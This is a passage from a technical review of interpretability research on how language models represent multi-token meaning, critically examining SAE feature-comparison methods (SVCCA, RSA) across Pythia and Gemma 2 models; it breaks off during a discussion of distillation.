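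The score was a poor detector of phrases when the researchers used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units. Of about 1,800 recurring sequences it picked out in Llama-2-7b, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but the top sequence in one article was ". After the Games she commented", followed by an opening quotation mark.

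### Heads that copy concepts

More direct evidence comes from the attention heads that copy text from earlier in a prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied these heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They found that some heads copy the next token, while others copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

Their test separates the two kinds of copying. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt consists of random tokens, the word "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again and finally "w". A second prompt has different tokens in its first half, so it contains nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second. They scored the head by

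$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\Big)$$

where $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and $c_2$ is the second token of a name ("ax" in the example). At the position where they inserted the output, the next token is "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely one step later must have carried more than the next token. When random tokens took the place of names, the largest effects were at most a third as large, so these heads don't simply copy arbitrary lists of tokens.

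Heads with high copying scores tend to attend to the last token of a name or word. Before copying "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), concept heads in Llama-2-7b attended to "ane", while token heads attended to "window". Across all heads in that model, the copying score had a moderate correlation of 0.44 with attention to last tokens. Attention can also spread over the other pieces, perhaps because "window" and "p" are enough for the model to predict the word.

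Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept heads made the model less accurate at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, though it could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy exactly. The two Llama models and OLMo behaved alike, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia.

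Concept heads carry information that does not depend on the language. The researchers took the output of the top 80 concept heads as the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it as the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

These results suggest that the meaning of a word or name is available at its last token, while the tokens that spell it remain at their own positions, where token heads read them one at a time.

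### Word arithmetic in a concept subspace

The weights of concept heads also make it possible to isolate the part of a vector that concerns meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices with which the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b read a vector and write their output:

$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 80} W_O^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)}$$

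Multiplying a vector $x$ by this matrix, the "concept lens", gives roughly what the heads would pass on from it. The researchers tested the result with analogies. They took the last-token vectors for Athens, Greece and China, each after the words "She travelled to", and computed

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

The answer counts as correct if the transformed vector for Beijing is the closest of all the word vectors in the task. For capital cities, accuracy was 80% with the transformed vectors and 47% with the untransformed ones. The 80% matched the model's own accuracy when prompted with five examples.

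Information other than meaning can distort the result of adding and subtracting word vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers for meaning and a third for spelling, with Athens at (1, 1, 5), Greece at (1, 0, 0), China at (2, 0, 1) and Beijing at (2, 1, 0). Athens − Greece + China is then (2, 1, 6), which is closer to Athens than to Beijing. Without the third number, the result is (2, 1), which is exactly the meaning of Beijing.

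A second lens, built from token heads, works better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". On the project's website, Feucht, Wallace and Bau report accuracies on these spelling tasks of around 80% with this lens and around 30% with untransformed vectors. Untransformed vectors reach about 50% for capital cities.

The term "subspace" is only approximate here because the lens, with 80 heads, preserves all 4,096 dimensions to some extent. However, accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions. The results cover one model and do not separate single-token words from words split into several tokens. They show that word meaning occupies a limited part of the vector at one position, but not how a phrase's meaning gets there. Other methods search without labels for subspaces that track the current semantic unit.

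### Fixed expressions and free combinations

Among fixed expressions, the evidence is strongest for names. Like split words, they show erasure, and concept heads copy them. Feucht and colleagues also cite earlier studies of factual recall and text classification that found information about names and phrases at their last tokens.

There is less evidence for idioms and phrasal verbs. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) compares the vector at "up" in phrases such as "give up" with the vector for "up" as a separate preposition. The two vectors are less similar when the phrase is more frequent or predictable, and the effect of predictability appears in earlier layers in larger models. The paper presents this as a sign that models store common phrases as wholes. But the lower similarity shows only that "up" has lost some of its usual content.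 The vector might represent a different sense of "up", as with "bank" after "river", rather than the meaning of the phrase.

In a free combination such as "happy child", the vector at the last word holds at least some information about the earlier words. The probes used to study token erasure could often recover the previous token from an ordinary position, and almost always could for single-token names. The vector at "child" may therefore carry information about "happy", but that alone would not mean it represents the combined meaning of the phrase.

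*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) tests how the parts of a phrase combine. It uses embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which produce one vector for a whole text. The vector for "red ball" was close to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball", and closer to that sum than to either word's vector alone. With the Google and Mistral models, only the vector for "red-colored ball" was closer to the "red ball" vector than the sum was.

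Embedding models have to gather meaning into one vector because they output a single vector, so the result doesn't establish that an ordinary language model does the same at the token "ball". If it does, and if the sum is a good approximation there too, an SAE could represent "red ball" with one feature for "red" and another for "ball", without a feature for the phrase.

### Texts that imply a class

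A text can also convey a concept without naming it, as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" does for France. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that if later parts of a transformer read a concept through a linear map, the concept must occupy the same subspace in every context. The argument assumes that the concept is linearly readable at one position, so it can't show that the meaning of a phrase is readable in this way.

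For each SAE, one experiment in Llama-3-8B compared the 32 features most active on a class name with the 32 most often active across the class's examples. The two lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

Saurez and colleagues give no chance baseline for these numbers. Two random lists of 32 features from a dictionary of $M$ features share $32^2/M$ features on average. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, the average is 0.25. But if only 64 of those features are ever active on texts about animals, two random lists from those 64 would share 16 on average, which is more than the overlap for mammals. Some of the shared features could also respond to animals in general. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the features for "fish" with those for examples of birds.

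The data also limit what the overlap can show about multi-token meaning. The main text describes sentences that imply a class, but the appendix describes the animals data as species names. A feature shared by "fish" and "trout" would show that the model represents a trout as a fish, which does not require combining meaning across a sentence. The SAEs were trained on the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the residual stream, so each SAE receives only what one head has just gathered, without the rest of the vector at that position.

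Another of their tests did compare classes. On four datasets, in 86% to 98% of heads, the vector for a class name was more similar to examples of its own class than to those of other classes. The dataset most relevant to longer texts consists of sentences that each express one of six emotions. With the emotion names as directions, the best head in Llama-3-8B classified 52% of the sentences correctly, compared with 17% for guessing. With SAE features, the best head reached 38%. Choosing the best head in the model raises both figures, but they suggest that one position carries some of a sentence's meaning and that SAE features lose part of it.

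### Whole passages

The evidence that meaning is spread across tokens is strongest for passages. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measures how well a language model's vectors for the text it generates match the vectors of vision models. One measure is whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The average of the vectors across all generated tokens matched better than the vector at any single token, including the last. The match improved as the average included more tokens, in tests of up to 512 tokens.

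The researchers also divided the generated text into segments and tried different weights for each. The best mixtures gave some weight to every segment, so no single segment made the others redundant.

Averaging over positions can help even when information isn't spread across them. If every position held a noisy copy of the same meaning, an average would cancel some of the noise and be more accurate than any single copy. Generated text may also add details that earlier positions could not contain. Matching against a vision model tests only the content that text and images share, which may be a small part of what a passage means.

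Even so, a standard SAE receives none of these averages. If positions hold different parts of a passage's meaning, the SAE can at best assign features to the parts, which researchers then have to combine. If positions hold noisy copies of the whole meaning, an SAE could learn a feature for it, but that feature would be less reliable at any one token than a measure that uses all the tokens. Either possibility is a reason to study the vectors of several positions together.

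## Comparing sets of related features across two models

Son and colleagues used Lan and colleagues' method to compare groups of SAE features, and did not examine the vectors of several positions together. What their scores can show about multi-token meaning therefore depends on what the method measures and which features it includes.

Researchers can't compare the decoder vectors of two models number by number. Vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers and those in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584, and even two models of equal size generally use different directions for the same concept. But the features may still be arranged the same way relative to one another, a hypothesis Lan and colleagues call "analogous feature universality". In both models, for example, the feature for "joy" might be close to the one for "glee" and far from the one for "Tuesday".

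### Pairing the features

To compare two arrangements, researchers need to know which feature in one model corresponds to which in the other. Lan and colleagues find the pairs in five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active each feature is at each token.
2. For each feature in one model, find the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
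3. Drop a pair if punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding token is among the five tokens that activate a feature most.
4. Drop pairs that have none of their top five tokens in common, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
5. Drop pairs in which several features have the same partner, so that the remaining pairs are one-to-one.

Filtering removes most features. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, two small models from the research group EleutherAI, each SAE has 32,768 features. The token filters left 8,170 feature pairs, of which 4,796 were one-to-one, so 15% of each SAE's features remained. Across the main experiments, typically about 20% remained.

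The researchers also computed the correlations from little text, about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models. A feature active on one token in a thousand would be active only 20 to 30 times. However, the scores for the Pythia models changed little when the researchers used three times as much text.

### Two scores for an arrangement

Once the features are paired, their decoder vectors become the rows of two matrices, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, so that row $i$ of each matrix belongs to pair $i$. Lan and colleagues compare the matrices with two measures.

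SVCCA, or singular vector canonical correlation analysis, starts by subtracting the average from each column and decomposing each matrix:

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^T, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^T$$

The columns of $U_X$ give each feature's place along the main directions in which the set varies, with the strongest direction first. The method keeps the first $k$ columns on each side and discards the rest as noise. It then looks for the mixture of columns from $U_X$ and the mixture from $U_Y$ that correlate most strongly across the pairs, then for the next such mixtures at right angles to those, and so on. The resulting correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ are the singular values of $U_{X,k}^T U_{Y,k}$, and the score is their average:

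$$\text{SVCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

RSA, or representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions. It uses the distances between features within each model:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \|x_i - x_j\|_2, \qquad \text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{Spearman}\big(D(X), D(Y)\big)$$

Spearman's correlation compares rank orders, so the RSA score is high if the features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Rotating one model's vectors changes neither the RSA score nor the SVCCA score. Stretching the directions SVCCA keeps doesn't change the SVCCA score either, but it can change the order of the distances and therefore the RSA score.

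### A pentagon in each model

Suppose each model has five related features whose decoder vectors are the corners of a regular pentagon, numbered 0 to 4 around the pentagon, and one pentagon is a rotated copy of the other. If corner $k$ in one model is paired with corner $k$ in the other, both scores are 1.

Now pair corner $k$ with corner $2k$, counting around the pentagon, so that corners 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 go with 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Up to rotation, the columns of $X$ are $\cos(2\pi k/5)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/5)$, and those of $Y$ are $\cos(4\pi k/5)$ and $\sin(4\pi k/5)$. The dot product of any column of $X$ with any column of $Y$ is zero. No linear combination of the columns of $X$ therefore correlates with any linear combination of the columns of $Y$, so SVCCA is 0. RSA is −1 because neighbouring corners in one model are paired with corners two steps apart in the other.

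Five features allow 120 pairings, which fall into four types:

| Pairing | Number of pairings | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or off only by a turn or reflection | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| As above, with two corners swapped | 50 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| $k$ with $2k$, with two corners swapped | 50 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| $k$ with $2k$, or the same with a turn or reflection | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all pairings | 120 | 0.57 | 0 |

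A random pairing therefore has an average SVCCA score of 0.57, although it contains no information about which features correspond. Since 10 of the 120 pairings score 1, a random pairing has a one in twelve chance of a perfect score, so even the correct pairing would fail a significance test at the usual 5% level.

### Why small sets score high

With three features in two dimensions, SVCCA is always 1 unless the features lie on a line. Subtracting the average makes the three numbers in each column add up to zero, so the columns can vary in only two dimensions. The two columns of $X$ span both dimensions, and so do the two columns of $Y$ in any order. Every mixture of the columns of $X$ therefore has a perfect match among the mixtures of the columns of $Y$, and vice versa.

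More generally, if SVCCA keeps $k$ directions from each model, the average of $\rho^2$ over all possible pairings of $n$ features is $k/(n-1)$. This average is 1 for the three features and 0.5 for the pentagon, so SVCCA scores for sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are data points. Canonical correlation without the truncation step is such a measure. Lan and colleagues' smallest set for the Pythia models has 24 features, with vectors of 512 numbers in one model and 768 in the other, so without truncation almost any pairing would score 1.

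The score therefore depends heavily on how many directions the researchers keep, and there is no single convention. Kornblith and colleagues describe the original SVCCA as keeping enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps ten. With ten directions and 24 features, $\rho^2$ for a random pairing would average 0.43. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) calls the measure "ill-posed" unless there are comfortably more data points than directions. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) omits SVCCA from several comparisons because its results varied between random batches and the computation sometimes failed.

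Lan and colleagues' scores for random pairings suggest they kept very few directions, perhaps only one. With one direction per model, the score of a random pairing averages about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.16 for 24 features and 0.05 for 228. With two, the averages would be about 0.23 and 0.08. The reported averages are 0.15 and 0.05, and the averages for the other feature sets fit one direction about as well. If this inference is right, a high SVCCA score means both models place the features in a similar order along one main direction, though the rest of the arrangement could still differ.

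### Groups of features for one concept

Lan and colleagues sorted the paired features into concepts by their top five tokens, using single-token keywords that GPT-4 listed for each concept. They removed ambiguous keywords by hand, but the list for "emotions" still includes "free" and "kind" along with "joy" and "calm".

They compared each group's score with two baselines. One keeps the group but shuffles the pairs, which tests whether it matters which feature goes with which. The other uses randomly selected sets of features of the same size, which tests whether any two sets would score as high. Every concept group beat the random sets in every layer, so they report detailed results only for shuffling:

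| Concept | Pythia-70m and 160m: features | SVCCA | Shuffled | RSA | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B: features | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
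| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

These scores are for layers 3 and 5 of the Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of the Gemma models. All are significant at the 5% level except the score for countries in the Gemma models, where 7% of shuffled pairings scored at least as high. That group is the smallest, so the test had less power to detect a similarity.

The gaps between the paired and shuffled scores are too large for set size to explain. The pairing step doesn't guarantee these gaps either, because it matches features by their activations, while the scores compare decoder vectors. In these models, features that are active on the same tokens tend to have corresponding positions in the arrangement of decoder vectors.

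It is less clear that the concepts contribute to this result. Shuffling shows that the pairing matters, but a group of well-matched features with unrelated meanings might also score higher than its shuffled version. The random sets can't rule this out unless their features are as well matched as those in the concept groups. A better control would be random samples of well-matched pairs from the whole layer, which Lan and colleagues suggest for future work.

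The similarity may also come from individual words. Of the 24 Pythia-70m features in the emotions group, four have "free" among their top tokens, another four have "pain" and three have "smile". Lan and colleagues don't consider these words greatly over-represented. But if SVCCA uses only one direction, much of the score could come from a direction that separates the "free" features from the others, and that separation would have little to do with emotion.

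The choice of layers also affects the reported scores. The two Pythia models have 55 pairs of layers, excluding layer 0, and Lan and colleagues chose one of them as an example of high similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the best score in such a search rises with the number of comparisons, even if the models have nothing in common. They correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data and comparing the best real score with the best shuffled ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the general pattern, since whole-layer similarity was significant for almost all the Pythia layer pairs, but the scores in the table are probably higher than those of a typical pair.

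### Low agreement on distances

The two measures also disagree for whole layers. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B have an SVCCA score of 0.70 but an RSA score of 0.195. Both are well above the averages for random pairings, which are 0.009 for SVCCA and 0.0004 for RSA. Still, an RSA score of 0.195 is a weak rank correlation, in which the order of distances in one model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Even Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, which share most of their training, have an RSA score of only 0.25 at layer 12, compared with 0.84 for SVCCA.

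Part of the reason may be geometric. SAE training usually fixes the length of decoder vectors at 1, and unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Most distances between a layer's decoder vectors are then close to $\sqrt{2}$, and their order means little. Agreement about which features are close together would therefore barely affect the RSA score.

If this were the whole explanation, RSA should be higher within a concept, where more of the features are related. It is for some concepts, such as month names, a group of 32 features in the Pythia models with an RSA score of 0.76. There are only twelve months, so some must have several features, and these are probably close together in both models. But the countries group, also with 32 features, scores 0.72 on SVCCA and only 0.10 on RSA.

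Lan and colleagues report only SVCCA and RSA. A measure based on nearest neighbours would test more directly whether related features stay together. One such measure is the share of each feature's $m$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. For unrelated sets of $n$ features, this share averages $m/(n-1)$, whatever the number of dimensions. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance in comparisons of vision and language models, the apparent convergence on several global measures largely disappeared, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. Their data points were inputs, so the result may not hold for SAE features.

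### The features that the filters remove

The token filters raise the scores considerably. In a test with two SAEs for a one-layer model trained on children's stories, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven other tokens, chosen at random, made no difference.

Lan and colleagues' explanation is that attention may have gathered information from earlier tokens by the time a model reaches an exclamation mark. The exclamation mark may carry information about the name in "I am BOB!" and about eating in "that cat ate!". Two features that are both active on exclamation marks could therefore encode different things, and pairing them by activation would be a mistake. If so, the filter removes features that encode several earlier tokens, the features most relevant to Son and colleagues' claim.

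Requiring a shared top token creates a similar bias. A feature for death in idioms might have "bucket" and "dust" among its top tokens in one model and "farm" and "ghost" in the other, so the pair would be dropped. A phrase feature that passes may still be left out of its concept group. For example, a grief feature that activates at the end of "broken heart" would not count as an emotion, because "heart" is not on the keyword list.

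These biases favour single-token features, but a shared token alone does not produce a high score. Layer 0 showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other model, even though single-token features in GPT-2 small are most concentrated in that layer. Shared tokens are therefore unlikely to fully explain the similarity in later layers.

The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, since it matches activations token by token. This mostly limits comparisons to models from the same family, which often have similar training data and design. Similar arrangements of features in such models are weak evidence that language models in general organise a concept the same way.

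### Comparison with a randomized model

An SAE can find interpretable features even in a model with random weights, because some of the structure comes from the text. Lan and colleagues therefore compared SAEs for Pythia-70m with SAEs for a copy with all weights randomized except the embeddings. The SVCCA and RSA scores were both very low, and Lan and colleagues concluded that the similarity between trained models reflects what the models have learned.

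The test has two weaknesses. First, only about 1% of the feature pairs remained after filtering. The researchers trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for EleutherAI's, and other comparisons using SAEs with so little training also kept few pairs, usually 2% to 4%. Second, the test compares a trained model with a random one, but measuring how much similarity the text alone can produce would require comparing two random models.

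### Whether SAEs find the same features twice

If two SAEs for the same model learn different features, then differences between the features found in two models may be due to the SAEs. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m that differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The average SVCCA score for the same layer was 0.376, lower than any of the concept scores for two different Pythia models. Again, these SAEs had little training. For the one-layer story model, SAEs with different seeds reached 0.94.

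*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared individual features. It counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

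An earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller dictionaries and from SAEs that penalize the sum of the activations. They also found SAEs with this penalty more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active.

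According to Paulo and Belrose, all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. This could make features in neighbouring layers of one model look more alike than they would with independent seeds. The shared seed probably matters less for comparisons between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose vectors have different lengths, but there is no test with other seeds to confirm this.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features reappear across 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Around 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features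 reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study partly because the criterion ignores the encoder, and the dictionary was also smaller.

Removing stable features damaged the model's reconstructed activations and predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features also seem more likely to involve phrases. The word "phrase" appears in 32% of their automatic descriptions but only 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable features, which more often mention parts of words. A description that mentions phrases is weak evidence that a feature encodes a phrase's meaning, but the difference suggests that features for longer units do not arise mainly from the choice of random seed.

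Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of features can be more reproducible than their members. Unstable features from different SAEs rarely match one by one, but the linear subspaces they span are similar. An experiment with synthetic data shows how this can happen. The researchers generated vectors from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. They found similar subspaces for the 20 features in the plane, but divided them into different directions each time.

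This is better evidence for Son and colleagues' preference for subspaces than Lan and colleagues' scores, which cover only features that already have a partner. But the unstable features in GPT-2 span a subspace with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another, so these features seem to occupy a distinctive region. However, that region groups features by how often they reappear, and their meanings need not be related, so it is not a semantic subspace.

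## The multi-token experiment on Gemma 2

Son and colleagues applied Lan and colleagues' method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to test whether a small and a larger model represent concepts similarly. Most of their results concern whole layers or single concepts. For phrases, they report only two scores, both for one pair of concepts, emotion and time, and they call these experiments preliminary.

### Unions and phrases

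To make a word list for each concept, Son and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write lists of words and kept the words that the lists had in common. They then added hyponyms (more specific terms, such as "terrier" for "dog") from WordNet, a database of English words. A feature belongs to a concept if its most activating tokens include a word from the list.

The experiment combined concepts in two ways. An "overlapping subspace" uses the union of two word lists. For emotions and people, it would contain features for "happy" and features for "child", but no feature would have to relate to both. A "multi-token subspace", the only one of the two relevant to multi-token meaning, uses phrases that join a word from each list, such as "happy child".

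| Features compared between the two models | SVCCA |
|---|---|
| Whole layers, early in both models | about 0.35 |
| Whole layers, best pair | 0.73 |
| Unions of two concepts | 0.62 and 0.63 |
| Union of country and people | 0.03 |
| Emotion and time as phrases, layer 6 of the 2B model and layer 2 of the 9B model | 0.27 |
| Emotion and time as phrases, layer 6 of the 2B model and layer 10 of the 9B model | 0.53 |

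With shuffled pairs, both phrase comparisons averaged 0.02, and Son and colleagues report p-values of 0.0. The union of country and people averaged 0.13 when shuffled, so its real pairing scored worse than the shuffled average.

The difference between the two phrase scores fits a pattern that also holds for whole layers. The middle layers of the two models match each other best, and layers near either end match less well. Layer 6 of 26 and layer 10 of 42 are both about a quarter of the way through their models, while layer 2 of 42 is near the start.

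Son and colleagues conclude that the models encode phrases similarly and that similar subspaces interact similarly with the models. They do not set out the argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. The selected features represent phrases.
2. A score above the shuffled baseline means that the two models arrange these features alike.
3. A score above those of single concepts means that the models encode something about the phrase beyond its words.
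4. Features that two models arrange alike also have like effects in both.

### Selecting features for a phrase

A feature's top tokens are single tokens, so "happy child" can never be one of them. Searching the top tokens for the exact phrase would select no features at all. Son and colleagues must have used some other rule, but they do not state it. At least three are possible:

- They could have selected features with a word from either list among their top tokens. The phrase group would then be the same as the union.
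- They could have required a word from both lists. A feature with "happy" and "child" among its top tokens may respond to each word in a different text, so even this rule does not require a phrase.
- They could have run the phrases through the models and selected the features that became active. This would catch any feature for the phrase, along with features for each word and features that are active on most text.

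The number of selected features would help to distinguish these rules, but the table of phrase results does not include it. The shuffled baseline allows a rough estimate, because random pairings score lower in larger sets: about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ on average if SVCCA keeps one direction per model, as Lan and colleagues' baselines suggest. An average of 0.02 then implies

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.8}{0.02}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

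or between about 1,000 and 2,800 features, given the rounding. With two directions, the estimate would be about 3,300.

That is roughly the size of a whole layer after filtering. When Lan and colleagues paired layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B with four layers of Gemma-1-2B, between 1,266 and 3,336 one-to-one pairs remained. The phrase group may therefore have included most of the features that had a partner. In the same study, the time and emotions groups for those two models had 228 and 35 features at another pair of layers. Combined, they would have a shuffled average of about 0.05.

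This inference rests on one rounded number, and Son and colleagues don't confirm it. The WordNet terms may have made their lists much longer, and an average over only a few shuffles could be low by luck. But both phrase comparisons have the same low baseline, and the formula gives a plausible answer for the union of country and people. There, a baseline of 0.13 implies about 40 features, close to the 57 that Lan and colleagues' groups for the two concepts would have together.

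A loose text search could explain such a large group. If a program accepts any top token that appears anywhere in a phrase, "happy child" matches "app", "hi" and "a". Lan and colleagues guarded against a related error by excluding features that respond to "king" only as part of "seeking". Selecting every feature active on the phrases could also produce a large group, since each position activates dozens of features, most of which may be unrelated to the phrase.

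Even a strict rule would need enough text to include the relevant phrases. Lan and colleagues list 49 emotion words and 83 time words, which make about 4,000 phrases with the emotion word first. Some, such as "sad day", are common, but many, such as "wrath biweekly", are unlikely. A sample of 22,500 tokens, the amount they used for most of their Gemma comparisons, would contain very few of these phrases, so a feature specific to one of them might never activate.

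### Scores above the shuffled baseline

The p-values show that the pairing matters. Whatever the phrase group contains, the features that correspond in activity also correspond to some extent in how their decoder vectors are arranged. But in a large group, even a small score can be significant. With 1,600 features and one direction, a score of 0.05 would already be significant at the 5% level.

Features in general also pass this test. Lan and colleagues had another baseline, random sets of the same size, but Son and colleagues do not report it for their phrases. The most useful comparison would be with random samples of paired features from the same two layers, because a large sample should score about as high as the whole layers do. Whole-layer scores run from about 0.35 in early layers to 0.73, so phrase scores of 0.27 and 0.53 do not stand out. If the phrase group did contain most of the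 paired features, its score would largely repeat the whole-layer score.

The phrase results also use only SVCCA. For single concepts, Son and colleagues also report RSA scores, which are much lower. For layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, they appear to peak at about 0.17, and the score for people and roles falls below zero at layer 2 of the larger model. The highest RSA score plotted for any concept is around 0.30, for biology. Without RSA scores for phrases, it is unknown whether the same phrase features are close together in both models.

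SVCCA can also be unstable if it keeps only one or two directions. Suppose two models arrange a group of features in the same way, along one direction that separates countries from people and another that separates formal from informal words. If the two directions are almost equally strong, the first may be slightly stronger in one model and the second in the other. If SVCCA keeps only the strongest direction from each model, the score will be near 0 even though the arrangements are the same. Something like this may explain why the union of country and people scored only 0.03, while other unions scored 0.62 and 0.63.

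Lan and colleagues found a similar anomaly in a whole layer. Their score for layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m was 0.03 when several features could share a partner and 0.35 with only one-to-one pairs. They also report that concept groups scored "vastly better" with one-to-one pairs. A single low or high score may therefore depend more on choices such as how features are paired than on the concept.

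### Scores above those of single concepts

Phrases could score higher than single concepts if the models had learned matching representations of the combined meanings. In what appears to be the plot for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, single-concept scores peak near 0.40 in layers 10 to 19 of the larger model. The phrases scored 0.53 at layer 10, which is at least suggestive of such matching.

But a group that mixes two concepts can outscore either one without any phrase features. Suppose that in both models the main direction separates emotion features, which average +1 along it, from an equal number of time features, which average −1. Around these averages, the features in each concept scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and the scatter in one model is unrelated to the scatter in the other. Within each concept, the correlation between the models is then 0. For the mixed group it is

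$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between concepts}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 0.5$$

The two models agree only on which features concern emotion and which concern time, yet the score is close to the 0.53 for phrases.

The unions fit this explanation, since they contain features for separate words but scored 0.62 and 0.63, higher than either phrase comparison. If scoring higher than single concepts were a sign of phrase-level encoding, the unions would be better evidence for it than the phrases. The comparison is rough because scores vary with the concepts and the layers. A proper test would compare the phrases with the union of the same two lists at the same two layers.

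The score at layer 2 is another reason for doubt. It is already 0.27, more than ten times the baseline, but a well-developed representation of the phrase seems unlikely so early. Busigin and Pinter's results suggest that a model like Gemma 2 may need up to five layers to assemble even a single word split into tokens. Attention could have copied some information about "happy" to "child" by layer 2, but features for the individual words could also produce this score without any combined meaning.

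### From arrangement to effects

Son and colleagues claim that similar subspaces interact similarly with language models, but their measurements do not show this. Their scores compare decoder vectors, and a decoder vector's effect on the output depends on the layers that follow. They did not add or remove any features or record what either model wrote.

Two models could arrange the features for "happy", "sad" and "calm" in the same way while their later layers use them differently. One might use them to choose the next adjective, and the other mainly to keep a consistent tone. SVCCA would give the same score whether or not the later layers used the features in the same way. If the claim means only that the models represent concepts in similar ways, it repeats the second premise.

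### What the two models have in common

The choice of models also limits what any similarity between them can show. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), confirms that the company trained both the 2B and the 9B model by distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token $i$ a probability of $t_i$ at some point in a text, and the small model gives it $s_i$, the loss at that point is

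$$\text{loss} = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{1}{s_i}$$

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

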